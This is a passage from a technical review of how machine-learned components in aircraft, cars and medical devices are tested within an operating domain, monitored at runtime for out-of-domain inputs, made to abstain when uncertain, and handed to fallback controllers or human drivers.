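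Wiesbrock suggests correcting for this by weighting. If the maker has labelled each test image by condition, it can combine the error rates in whatever proportions the customer expects, without collecting new images. The corrected forecast is less certain because it depends heavily on the small groups. With 20 errors in 100 foggy images, the true error rate in fog could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, so the forecast for the foggy coast runs from about 1.5% to 3.2%. Weighting can't help with a condition that has no images. Ten snowy images without an error are hardly better, since they are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% in snow.

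By the 3/n rule, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 images, all handled without error. A maker can test that many for fog, snow and low sun taken one at a time, but ten parameters with four bands each give about a million combinations, which would need over 300 million images. The maker therefore has to use engineering judgement about which conditions might interact to choose which combinations to test separately.

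Searching through many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose the detector has the same error rate of 0.5% everywhere, and the maker sorts its images into 50 conditions with 100 images each. Four or five of those conditions will show an error rate of 2% or more by luck alone. The 20 errors in fog are far more than luck would explain at that rate. When the excess is smaller, the maker should collect fresh images of the suspect condition before redrawing the domain.

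Excluding the weak condition from the domain works only if users can avoid it. Wiesbrock imagines a train that has to detect people on the track and may miss at most one in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people at a hundredth of the permitted rate and dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the limit, and the system passes. A railway operator cannot exclude dark-skinned people from the domain the way an airline can cancel flights in fog. The system therefore has to meet the requirement for each group separately, and if it fails for one, the maker has to improve the model or withdraw it.

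### Two medical systems

In medicine, the trial of IDx-DR is a good example of evidence that fits a system's domain. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness, and reports a result without a specialist looking at the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. IDx, the company that Abràmoff founded, paid for it.

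Researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures. For comparison, professional photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, which an independent reading centre graded. Among the 819 people with complete results, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded the researchers' preset goals of 85% and 82.5%. The system could produce a result for 96.1% of patients.

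When the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in April 2018, it set a domain that closely followed the trial: adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one camera model, the Topcon NW400. It advised against use in pregnancy, when the disease can progress very quickly. A clinic with a different camera may get equally good results, but the trial does not show this.

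Fewer than 200 of the trial's participants had the disease, so the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, which includes rates below the goal. The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. About a quarter of the trial's participants had it, and at that frequency roughly three positive results in four are correct. In a clinic where 5% of patients have it, about one in three would be correct, even if every patient were inside the domain.

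The evidence for a model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, was much less closely connected to the model's use. The model continually scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

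Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This measure is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

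Epic had developed the model on records from three health systems. Part of the gap may come from differences between patients, but Epic also defined sepsis by billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. This difference is serious for a hospital that wants to identify sick patients sooner, because a model can accurately predict which patients will later have a billing code for sepsis and still be of little use to doctors who have not yet recognised the illness. The check covered a single hospital, so other hospitals may have had better or worse results, and they could not have known which from the developer's figures.

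An outside check can also support a company's account, as the IIHS study of Waymo did. In both cases, outsiders could do the check because they had records of what happened in service and chose their own definition of failure.

### From a safety target to a model's error rate

A hospital can judge a model by how many patients it misses, but for a model that is one component of an aircraft, the people responsible for safety have to work out how well it must perform from how often the aircraft is allowed to suffer a given failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that watches for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots if they are about to enter a restricted area.

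The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a failure of the warning counts as minor. Aviation guidance allows minor failures at an average rate of up to one per 1,000 flight hours. Pai builds on an earlier safety analysis that divides this allowance among the parts of the system. After adjusting for the number of signs an aircraft meets, he derives a limit of two failures per 10,000 taxi operations for the learned component, where a failure means not confirming a sign that is present.

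The component gets more than one chance. At the aircraft's top taxiing speed, the camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and ordinary software confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six of them. The component therefore fails when the model misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

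P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the misses. At p = 0.124, P is 0.0002, exactly the limit. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings P down to about one in 20,000. A model that misses the sign in one image out of ten can thus belong to a component that misses one sign in 20,000.

He then asks how many test images would show that the model meets the requirement. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that limits how far an average over a sample is likely to stray from the true average:

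Pr(|true error rate − measured error rate| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ηε²)

Here η is the number of independent test images and ε is the measurement error that the maker can tolerate. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a 0.1% risk that the error exceeds ε. This requires 26,393 images. Halving ε would quadruple that number.

This is better than choosing an accuracy target because it sounds high, but the first step depends on an assumption that Pai admits is false. The 12 images are successive views of the same scene, so whatever hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, all 12 succeed or fail together, and the component misses one sign in ten.

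Milder cases can also cause too many missed signs. Suppose a quarter of taxiing happens in rain, and the model misses the sign in 25% of rainy images and 5% of dry ones. The average is 10%, so the model meets its requirement. But even if the images within each approach are otherwise independent, the component misses about one sign in 70 when it rains, which makes its miss rate over all weather about 18 times the permitted rate. The average over images hides more than it did in the fog example, because the rule of six out of 12 nearly eliminates failures in dry weather but is much less effective in rain.

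Pai defends the assumption by saying that he uses it only to set the requirements. To verify the finished component, the maker has to test it on real sequences of images, against both the limit for single images and the limit for whole signs. This is the right remedy, but it brings back the testing that the calculation seemed to avoid. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below two in 10,000 takes about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign without a single miss. Pai acknowledges that the calculation also leaves out false alarms, which makes the requirements too lenient, and he has not yet validated the method.

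The second step works for any pattern of errors, but only if the test images are drawn from the conditions that the system will meet. If the maker photographs all 26,393 signs on dry days, it will measure an error rate of about 5%, half the rate that the requirement allows. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that this figure is close to the true error rate on dry days. The calculation would not show that the guarantee doesn't extend to rain, and another 26,393 dry images would only make the maker more confident.

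The proof of competence therefore depends partly on the domain description. Testers have to sample data in the proportions the description gives, or the maker can exclude rain from the domain and keep its existing evidence. In either case, Pai points out, the rest of the system has to make sure that the model receives only the kind of input that the tests covered.

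## Detecting that the system has left its domain

If a maker has tested its runway system only in clear daylight, a runtime monitor on board has to detect when the light fades or haze sets in. The monitor can check the conditions around the aircraft, the camera image, or the model's response to that image. Separate research communities developed these approaches, often using the same words for different things. In a paper presented in August 2026, Dario and colleagues sort them into three types and run one of each in series. The first monitor checks the conditions and the second checks the image, so either can reject an image before the model processes it. The third checks what the model then computes.

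### Measuring the conditions

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the limits in the domain description. Satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position, inertial sensors give its attitude, and a clock gives the height of the sun. If any value is outside its range, the monitor rejects the image. Engineers can verify these rules as they would any other conventional software.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested such a monitor on a drone standing in for an air taxi. The drone's model detects people on the landing pad. The domain covered altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a permitted area of an airfield. The team made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, and deliberately flew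 some of them outside these limits. On 587 labelled images, 74% of the model's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. On only the images from inside the domain, these figures were 96% and 87%.

This boundary separated good performance from bad far better than the approach path did in the runway experiment, partly because the team chose conditions well outside the limits, such as an altitude of 80 metres or a camera tilted by 45 degrees. The result provides little evidence about how the model would perform at 55 metres. Even inside the domain, the model missed 13% of the mannequins.

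Weather is harder to measure than altitude, and conditions that are each acceptable can be bad in combination. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, address this for self-parking cars. They sort fog into five bands by visibility in metres, and rain and light into bands of their own. A Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, combines the current bands to estimate how likely the car's object detector is to work correctly, and measures how uncertain that estimate is.

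They also use an algorithm to refine the limits from simulated drives. A person should review the rules such an algorithm produces, because here one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h in certain light and visibility, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in overlapping conditions if the rain is not too heavy.

A monitor can also use trends in its measurements to predict that a system is about to leave its domain. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a way to learn a monitor that makes this prediction from a sequence of observations. For an aircraft flying towards fog, a steady fall in visibility could trigger a warning before visibility reaches the domain's limit.

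None of these monitors can react to a condition that nobody listed or that no sensor measures, such as dirt on the camera lens.

### Comparing the image with the training data

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs that differ from the training data, whatever the cause. The version in the runway experiment computes four numbers from each image: its brightness, colour strength, variation in pixel values and number of edges. Engineers compute the same numbers for all the training images, fit a curve to each set and mark off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The detector rejects a new image if any of its four numbers falls in those extremes.

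Torens and colleagues showed that this can catch a fault that the first kind of monitor misses. For the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the drone's lens. The altitude, speed and camera angle were normal. Brightness, colour strength and pixel variety also looked similar to those on other flights, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01, while on flights inside the domain it never fell below 0.1. A different fault might not change any of these four image measures.

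Separate limits on each image property miss unusual combinations, so the drone team also used the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far an image is from the average of the training images, taking into account which properties usually rise and fall together. If bright training images tend to have many edges and dark ones few, a dark image with many edges gets a large distance even when its brightness and number of edges are each ordinary.

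It is unclear how unfamiliar an input must be before such a detector should reject it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the photographs in a standard test set in three steps. The model's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing in the photographs marks the point at which they stop being familiar. A detector that rejected every photograph at the first step would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

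A larger problem is that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, and counted how many of the model's errors it would catch. In at least half of their 18 experiments with new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, because the model had made those errors on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were instead blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker.

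These test sets contained many unfamiliar images, so the share of errors missed in use could be much larger. Suppose 1% of images are unfamiliar and the model gets all of them wrong, along with 4% of the familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would then catch only about one error in five.

### Checking the model's response

The third type of monitor looks for signs of error in what the model computes. Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, and the monitor can reject answers with a low score. It can also compare the answers of several models, or check whether successive answers are consistent. If a model detects a runway, misses it in one image and detects it again in the next, that suggests a mistake.

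For the runway task, Dario and colleagues ran the model on its training images and recorded the numbers in its last layer for each correct detection. They sorted these records into groups and defined a box for each group, which is a set of ranges, one for each number. In flight, the monitor rejects a detection unless its numbers all fall within one box.

Guérin and colleagues tested leaving out the model's wrong detections when drawing the boxes. A model gets some of its training images wrong, and these are often outliers that stretch the boxes. In their 54 test scenarios, leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in how many alarms were justified.

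### How the three monitors performed together

The three monitors together caught nearly half of the model's errors on the ordinary test images. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all 2,212 images, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
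| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Model's response | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues take the monitors' combined gain, which is nearly the sum of their individual gains, as evidence that they complement one another. But the residual hazard, in the third column, falls whenever a monitor rejects more images, even at random. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images and caught errors amounting to 9.7% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 8.2%. The system's error rate on the images it still answered fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

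The check on the model's response did best. About 38% of the images it rejected were wrong, nearly twice the overall rate, while for the check on the image the figure was about 21%. The order reversed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images:

| Test images | Model's error rate | Rejected by the image check | Rejected by the response check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
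| Strongest fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 17.0% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Strongest noise | 81.6% | 100% | 13.2% |

In the strongest noise, the model was wrong on four images in five, yet the check on its response accepted 87% of them. One possible reason is that this check examines the numbers behind each detection, so it has little to examine when the model detects nothing. The image check rejected every noisy image. It also rejected nearly every foggy image, although the model was still right on 71% of those. It treated images with medium blur almost like ordinary ones, even though the model's error rate nearly doubled.

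The monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones may improve on these figures. Dario and colleagues conclude that their system is unsuitable for a safety-critical aircraft because it would reject too many good images.

### When to abstain

A monitor that produces a score needs a threshold, and choosing one means weighing wrong answers against missing ones. Researchers describe the result with two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. In the notation of *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system with a risk score r(x) answers only when r(x) is at most a threshold τ, and its selective risk is

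R(τ) = Pr(the answer is wrong | r(x) ≤ τ)

The last two columns of the first table are coverage and selective risk, and multiplying them gives the residual hazard. With all three monitors, coverage was 59.2% and selective risk was 17.7%. A perfect score would have ranked every wrong answer below every right one, allowing coverage of 79.8% with no errors.

Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining in 1970, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) recounts. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and an abstention cost c. If the most likely answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, so the system should answer only if

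p > 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2, meaning that abstaining is 0.2 times as bad as a wrong answer. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. This requires only knowing which side of each limit the probability is on, not its exact value. If a false runway position is 100 times as bad as handing the landing to the pilot, c is 0.01 and the system should give a position only if the probability that it is correct is above 99%. A language model that guesses whenever it is unsure follows the rule for a very high c.

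*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general form in which the cost c can also vary from case to case. Handing over to the pilot at 1,000 feet leaves time to look for the runway, while at 200 feet it leaves very little. So c should rise as the aircraft descends, which means the system should accept less certain answers near the ground, because handing over has become a worse alternative.

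Chow's rule is optimal when p is the true probability, but a system has only the model's estimate. If the model reports 90% confidence on hazy images but is right on only 70% of them, then with c = 0.2 the system answers, for an average loss of 0.3, when abstaining would have given a loss of 0.2. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) points out that many abstention methods use scores from out-of-distribution detectors instead of confidences.

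*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that abstention worked less well as conditions moved away from the training data. The tests included cancer detection on images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". The paper also found that temperature scaling, a common correction that adjusts all the confidence scores by one constant, makes the scores more accurate on average but does not close this gap. With two possible answers, it doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence, so at any given coverage the system still abstains on the same ones.

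### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces trust in the model's confidence with a guarantee based on past errors. Suppose the runway model estimates the distance to the runway, and the maker holds back 99 approaches on which it knows the true distance. It would then proceed as follows:

1. Run the model once on each of the 99 approaches and record the size of its error.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 12 metres.
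3. On each new approach, report the model's estimate plus or minus 12 metres.

The reported range will contain the true distance with 90% probability if the new approach resembles the other 99, in the sense that all 100 were equally likely to come in any order. The new approach's error is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the recorded errors. In general, with n recorded errors and a permitted failure rate α, the maker takes the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

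The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how accurate it is. A poor model gets a wide range, and the system can abstain if the range is too wide for a landing. The same method works for categories, where the system reports every answer that fits well enough and abstains when more than one remains.

The 90% is an average, so the range can be less reliable in some conditions. If one approach in ten takes place in haze, the range could be right on every clear day and wrong on every hazy one. The 99 approaches also have to be independent, like the landings in a test.

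The more serious limitation is that the assumption that new cases resemble the recorded ones fails when the aircraft leaves its domain. If fog doubles every error, a range of plus or minus 12 metres covers only the errors that would have been under 6 metres in clear air. If those are half of all errors, the range covers 50% of errors instead of the guaranteed 90%, but the system still reports plus or minus 12 metres.

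A maker can apply the same ranking argument to a detector's unfamiliarity score. If the maker sets the alarm threshold using recorded images from inside the domain, it can guarantee that at most 5% of new images from inside the domain will raise a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover how many foggy images the detector will catch, because the recorded images contain no fog.

*SHIFT-JEV* aims to keep the selective risk of decision systems built on language models below a set limit as conditions change. In its set-up, the system may receive a batch of cases with known answers after each change. This suits a company that learns within weeks which of its decisions were wrong, but an aircraft that has just entered fog has no such batch.

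### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is out of domain, and a detector catches 95% of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of the others. In 100,000 frames:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Out of domain | 100 | 95 |
| In the domain | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| All | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. At ten camera frames a second, the pilot would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. Catching 100% of the out-of-domain frames instead of 95% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, because only about one in 19,000 frames without an alarm is out of domain.

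In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) describe the effect on people as alert fatigue. They add that a correct alarm may still be of no use, because some changes in the data do no harm, and that some failures involve no detectable change. In one of their examples, younger customers suddenly visit a shop's website less often, which triggers an alarm in a model that predicts who will stop buying. The cause might be an advertising campaign aimed at older people, which is harmless, or a competitor's sale, which calls for retraining, or a fault in the data pipeline. The alarm is the same in each case, so an engineer needs information from outside the model to identify the cause.

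Combining successive frames can make alarms much more reliable if false alarms are independent from frame to frame. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is out of the domain, each approach is entirely in or out, and the system reacts only to three alarms in a row. The chance of three false alarms in three frames is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, while the chance of three correct alarms is 0.95³, or 86%. About 87% of the alarms the system reacts to would then be real. However, the system would react slightly later and miss a few more exits, at least within the first three frames.

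In practice, whatever causes a false alarm in one frame is often still there in the next. Suppose one approach in 100 is to a runway whose unusual but permitted colour sets off the detector in every frame. Even if combining frames eliminated all other false alarms and caught every real exit from the domain, only one alarm in 11 would be real. Combining frames also doesn't help with changes the detector can't pick up. In the runway experiment, the image check rejected barely more images with medium blur than ordinary ones, so checking ten blurred frames would not have revealed the change.

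Evidence from another source can help when additional frames don't. If the weather report gives a 10% chance of fog instead of 0.1%, the same detector's first alarm has a 68% chance of being real. A visibility sensor on the ground can also confirm or rule out fog, because its mistakes depend little on the colour of the runway.

### What no detector can learn

Better detectors might reduce these problems, but there are mathematical limits to how general they can be. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm trained only on familiar examples can learn to reject unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best achievable error rate as it receives more examples, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration, where one distribution is of familiar inputs and the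 other of unfamiliar inputs.

Their first impossibility theorem shows that no algorithm can succeed on all such pairs, whatever kind of detector it trains, unless all the available detectors separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones in the same way.

Detection is difficult when an input could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones are hazy, and the hazy images in the two groups are otherwise indistinguishable. If 1% of all images in service are unfamiliar, the detector should accept hazy images, which gives an error rate of 0.5% instead of 9.9%. If half are unfamiliar, it should reject them, which gives an error rate of 5% instead of 25%. The training images are identical in both situations, so no algorithm can learn from them which choice is right.

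The second theorem removes this overlap by assuming that no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar. Learning is still impossible when three conditions all hold: the set of possible detectors has a finite VC dimension, at least one of them rejects any given input, and there is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept. VC dimension is a standard measure of flexibility, and a finite value normally guarantees that learning works. Here it fails for a reason similar to the problem with the kernel method's records at 0 and 2, which are consistent both with a world in which 1 is familiar and with one in which it isn't.

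Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that similar limits apply when success is judged by the area under the curve, the measure that Epic reported for its sepsis model.

These theorems rule out a detection method that works everywhere, though a particular detector may still work for a particular job. The maker therefore has to assume something about the unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues identify one such assumption, that the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet it, but there are too many possible images for anyone to collect a useful share. Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

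Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, make this idea of a clear difference precise. They first strengthen the earlier negative result by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even if an algorithm may take as many examples as each case requires. This disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. But if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar one, an algorithm can succeed by accepting whatever lies within τ of a training example and rejecting the rest.

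With records at 0 and 2 and a τ of 1.5, the rule accepts point 1, because no unfamiliar input can be that close to a familiar one. With a τ of 0.5, it rejects point 1 until a nearer record arrives. The rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as records accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, the maker can work out in advance how many records are enough. Detection also becomes learnable if the two kinds of input do not overlap and the probability of each changes gradually from place to place.

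Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on standard benchmarks because the images they have to tell apart are very different, such as photographs of frogs and photographs of house numbers. At the edge of an operating domain, the change is usually gradual. Clear air turns into fog by degrees, and an image taken at 10.1 kilometres of visibility looks almost the same as one taken at 9.9. If the maker has set the limit at 10 kilometres, a sensor that measures visibility can still apply it. Measurement is therefore the better tool for conditions that change gradually, while a learned detector is more useful for large, unexpected changes such as tape on the lens.

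*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee against arbitrary changes in the data requires either assumptions about the structure of those changes or letting the system abstain on some cases. In a variant called testable distribution shift, the system may reject a whole set of new data instead of judging inputs one at a time. Before flying to a new airport, an airline could collect a few weeks of images there and compare them as a group with the training data, since a difference too small to notice in one image can be obvious across thousands.

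## What the system does at the boundary

When a monitor rejects a model's output in a flying aircraft or a moving car, a fallback has to take control from whatever position and speed the model has left the vehicle in. If the fallback is worse than the learned system or takes over too late, the restriction can cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent.

### A simpler controller

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on critical systems without endangering them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to learned systems. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the system. The backup is a safe controller that is simple enough to verify but often can do little more than halt the system. A decision module switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares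 the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

The safe controller has to take over while it can still prevent a safety violation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the safe controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. A car heading towards a wall one metre away at 50 km/h is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

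Suppose a drone flies towards a fence at 10 metres per second, and its safe controller can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. The decision module checks only every half second, and in that time the learned controller could increase the drone's speed by 1 metre per second. If the module leaves the learned controller in charge at 12 metres, the drone may be 6.75 metres from the fence at the next check and need 12.1 metres to stop. Even if the safe controller then braked fully, the drone would hit the fence at about 7 metres per second. To be safe whatever the learned controller does, the module has to switch to the safe controller at 17.35 metres, which is the 5.25 metres the drone may cover before the next check plus the 12.1 it may then need to stop.

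*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) lists three ways to set the switching rule. The first is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the state can change in one step, as in the example. The second is to simulate the command the learned controller has proposed. If the drone is 16 metres away and the command is to hold its speed, it will be 11 metres away at the next check and need 10 metres to stop, so the module can let it continue. The third, which can be used if wind makes the motion uncertain, is to compute every state the drone might reach in one step and switch if any is unrecoverable.

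The paper also adds a rule for switching back, so that one gust doesn't leave the drone on its cruder controller for the rest of the flight. This rule should be stricter than the rule for switching away, or the drone may keep alternating between the two controllers at the boundary.

Designers rarely know the recoverable region exactly, and a cautious estimate makes the module switch too often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that reduce this caution by combining several fallback controllers. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the safe controller and the decision module to run correctly in every cycle, so a crash in the operating system they share with the learned controller can make both fail.

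The module also needs data on the system's state. It can use satellite navigation and a map to calculate the drone's distance from the fence. The runway model is harder to protect this way because it supplies the position that a safe controller would need. Its fallback requires a separate source of position data, such as a radio landing beam.

### ACAS Xu and proof over boxes

In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, lookup tables computed in advance provide a fallback that already covers the whole task. Once a second, the system looks up the distance to the other aircraft, the angles between them, both speeds and the time until they reach the same altitude. It then gives one of five advisories: do nothing, turn gently left or right, or turn sharply left or right. The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. Neural networks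 trained to imitate the tables are about 1,000 times smaller but do not match them perfectly (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*).

A hybrid design from 2021, described in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, uses the networks only where they provably agree with the tables. Its designers proceeded as follows:

1. Cut the input space into boxes whose corners are entries in the tables.
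2. List the advisories that the tables give at the corners of each box.
3. Try to prove that the network gives no other advisory anywhere in the box.
4. Where the proof fails, keep the table entries for that box.

In flight, a small program finds the current box and calls either the network or the stored entries.

For the proofs, the designers first ran a fast tool that overestimates the range of outputs possible within a box. If the overestimate contains only permitted advisories, the box passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and a slower tool has to check the box. For each set of networks, the fast tool took about 15 minutes and the slower ones took two to three days.

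Of the 304,000 boxes, about 41,000 (13%) failed for networks from earlier work, judging by the 974 kilobytes they took up at 24 bytes each. For the designers' own networks, the failed boxes took up about 4 kilobytes, or roughly 170 boxes. The aircraft would therefore need only a tiny part of the original tables.

This switch needs no safety margin like the drone's, because the tables can give advice from any state in their range. The tables give a single advisory in 87% of the boxes. In the rest, the network may give any advisory found at a corner, so its sequence of advisories can still differ from the tables'.

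The proofs also cover only a small part of the domain, in which two aircraft fly at the same altitude, one at 438 feet per second and the other at 414. The designers argue that these speeds are usually the worst case. The full input space has almost 37 billion boxes, about 121,000 times as many as the proofs cover. At the same pace, the slower tools would need more than 600 years to check them all on the same computers.

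Agreement with the tables does not prove that aircraft stay apart, either. Bak and Tran tested directly whether the earlier networks, working alone, keep them apart. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. They started from all states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other. They then worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that led to the later ones. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded the inputs to a grid before running the network.

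Near-collisions were found within a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, produced them too. In one case the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

Bak and Tran then narrowed the domain to drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe there by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a near-collision at 964 with the original networks. The proved domain has little practical use because it starts at about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. Random testing would have put the boundary much lower. In 150 million simulated encounters between aircraft at changing relative altitudes, they found no near-collision with the drone flying faster than 343 feet per second.

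### Handing over to a person

In a private car, the fallback is usually the driver, who may be watching a film. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

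When the car cannot continue, it issues a transition demand, which is a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. It must stop showing the film at once and escalate the warning within four seconds. It keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car starts slowing to a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows in such a stop, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. If the driver doesn't respond to a demand to take over at full speed, the car therefore travels for about 19 seconds and half a kilometre before it stops.

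When the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before getting there. For roadworks or missing lane markings, the regulation can only require a demand as soon as the car detects them. At 130 km/h, a car that detects roadworks 300 metres ahead will reach them in about eight seconds, before the ten seconds are over, unless it slows down. The regulation allows the car to slow down during the demand and requires an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent.

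The system therefore has to stay competent for some distance beyond the end of its domain. If a model fails as soon as rain starts, its maker cannot rely on a driver who may need ten seconds to take over. After a severe failure, the car may begin its stop immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the car can no longer meet all the requirements.

The car also has to check that a driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate movement of the head. If the driver takes hold of the wheel during a demand to take over, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive before the system switches off, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

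Checks on the driver's hands and eyes cannot establish that the driver understands the situation. Someone who looks up from a film has to work out how fast the car is going, who is alongside and why the car is handing back control. A driver can have both hands on the wheel within two seconds and then steer into a motorcycle. The quality of the first manoeuvre matters more than how quickly the driver grips the wheel, and an eye-tracking camera cannot measure that quality in advance.

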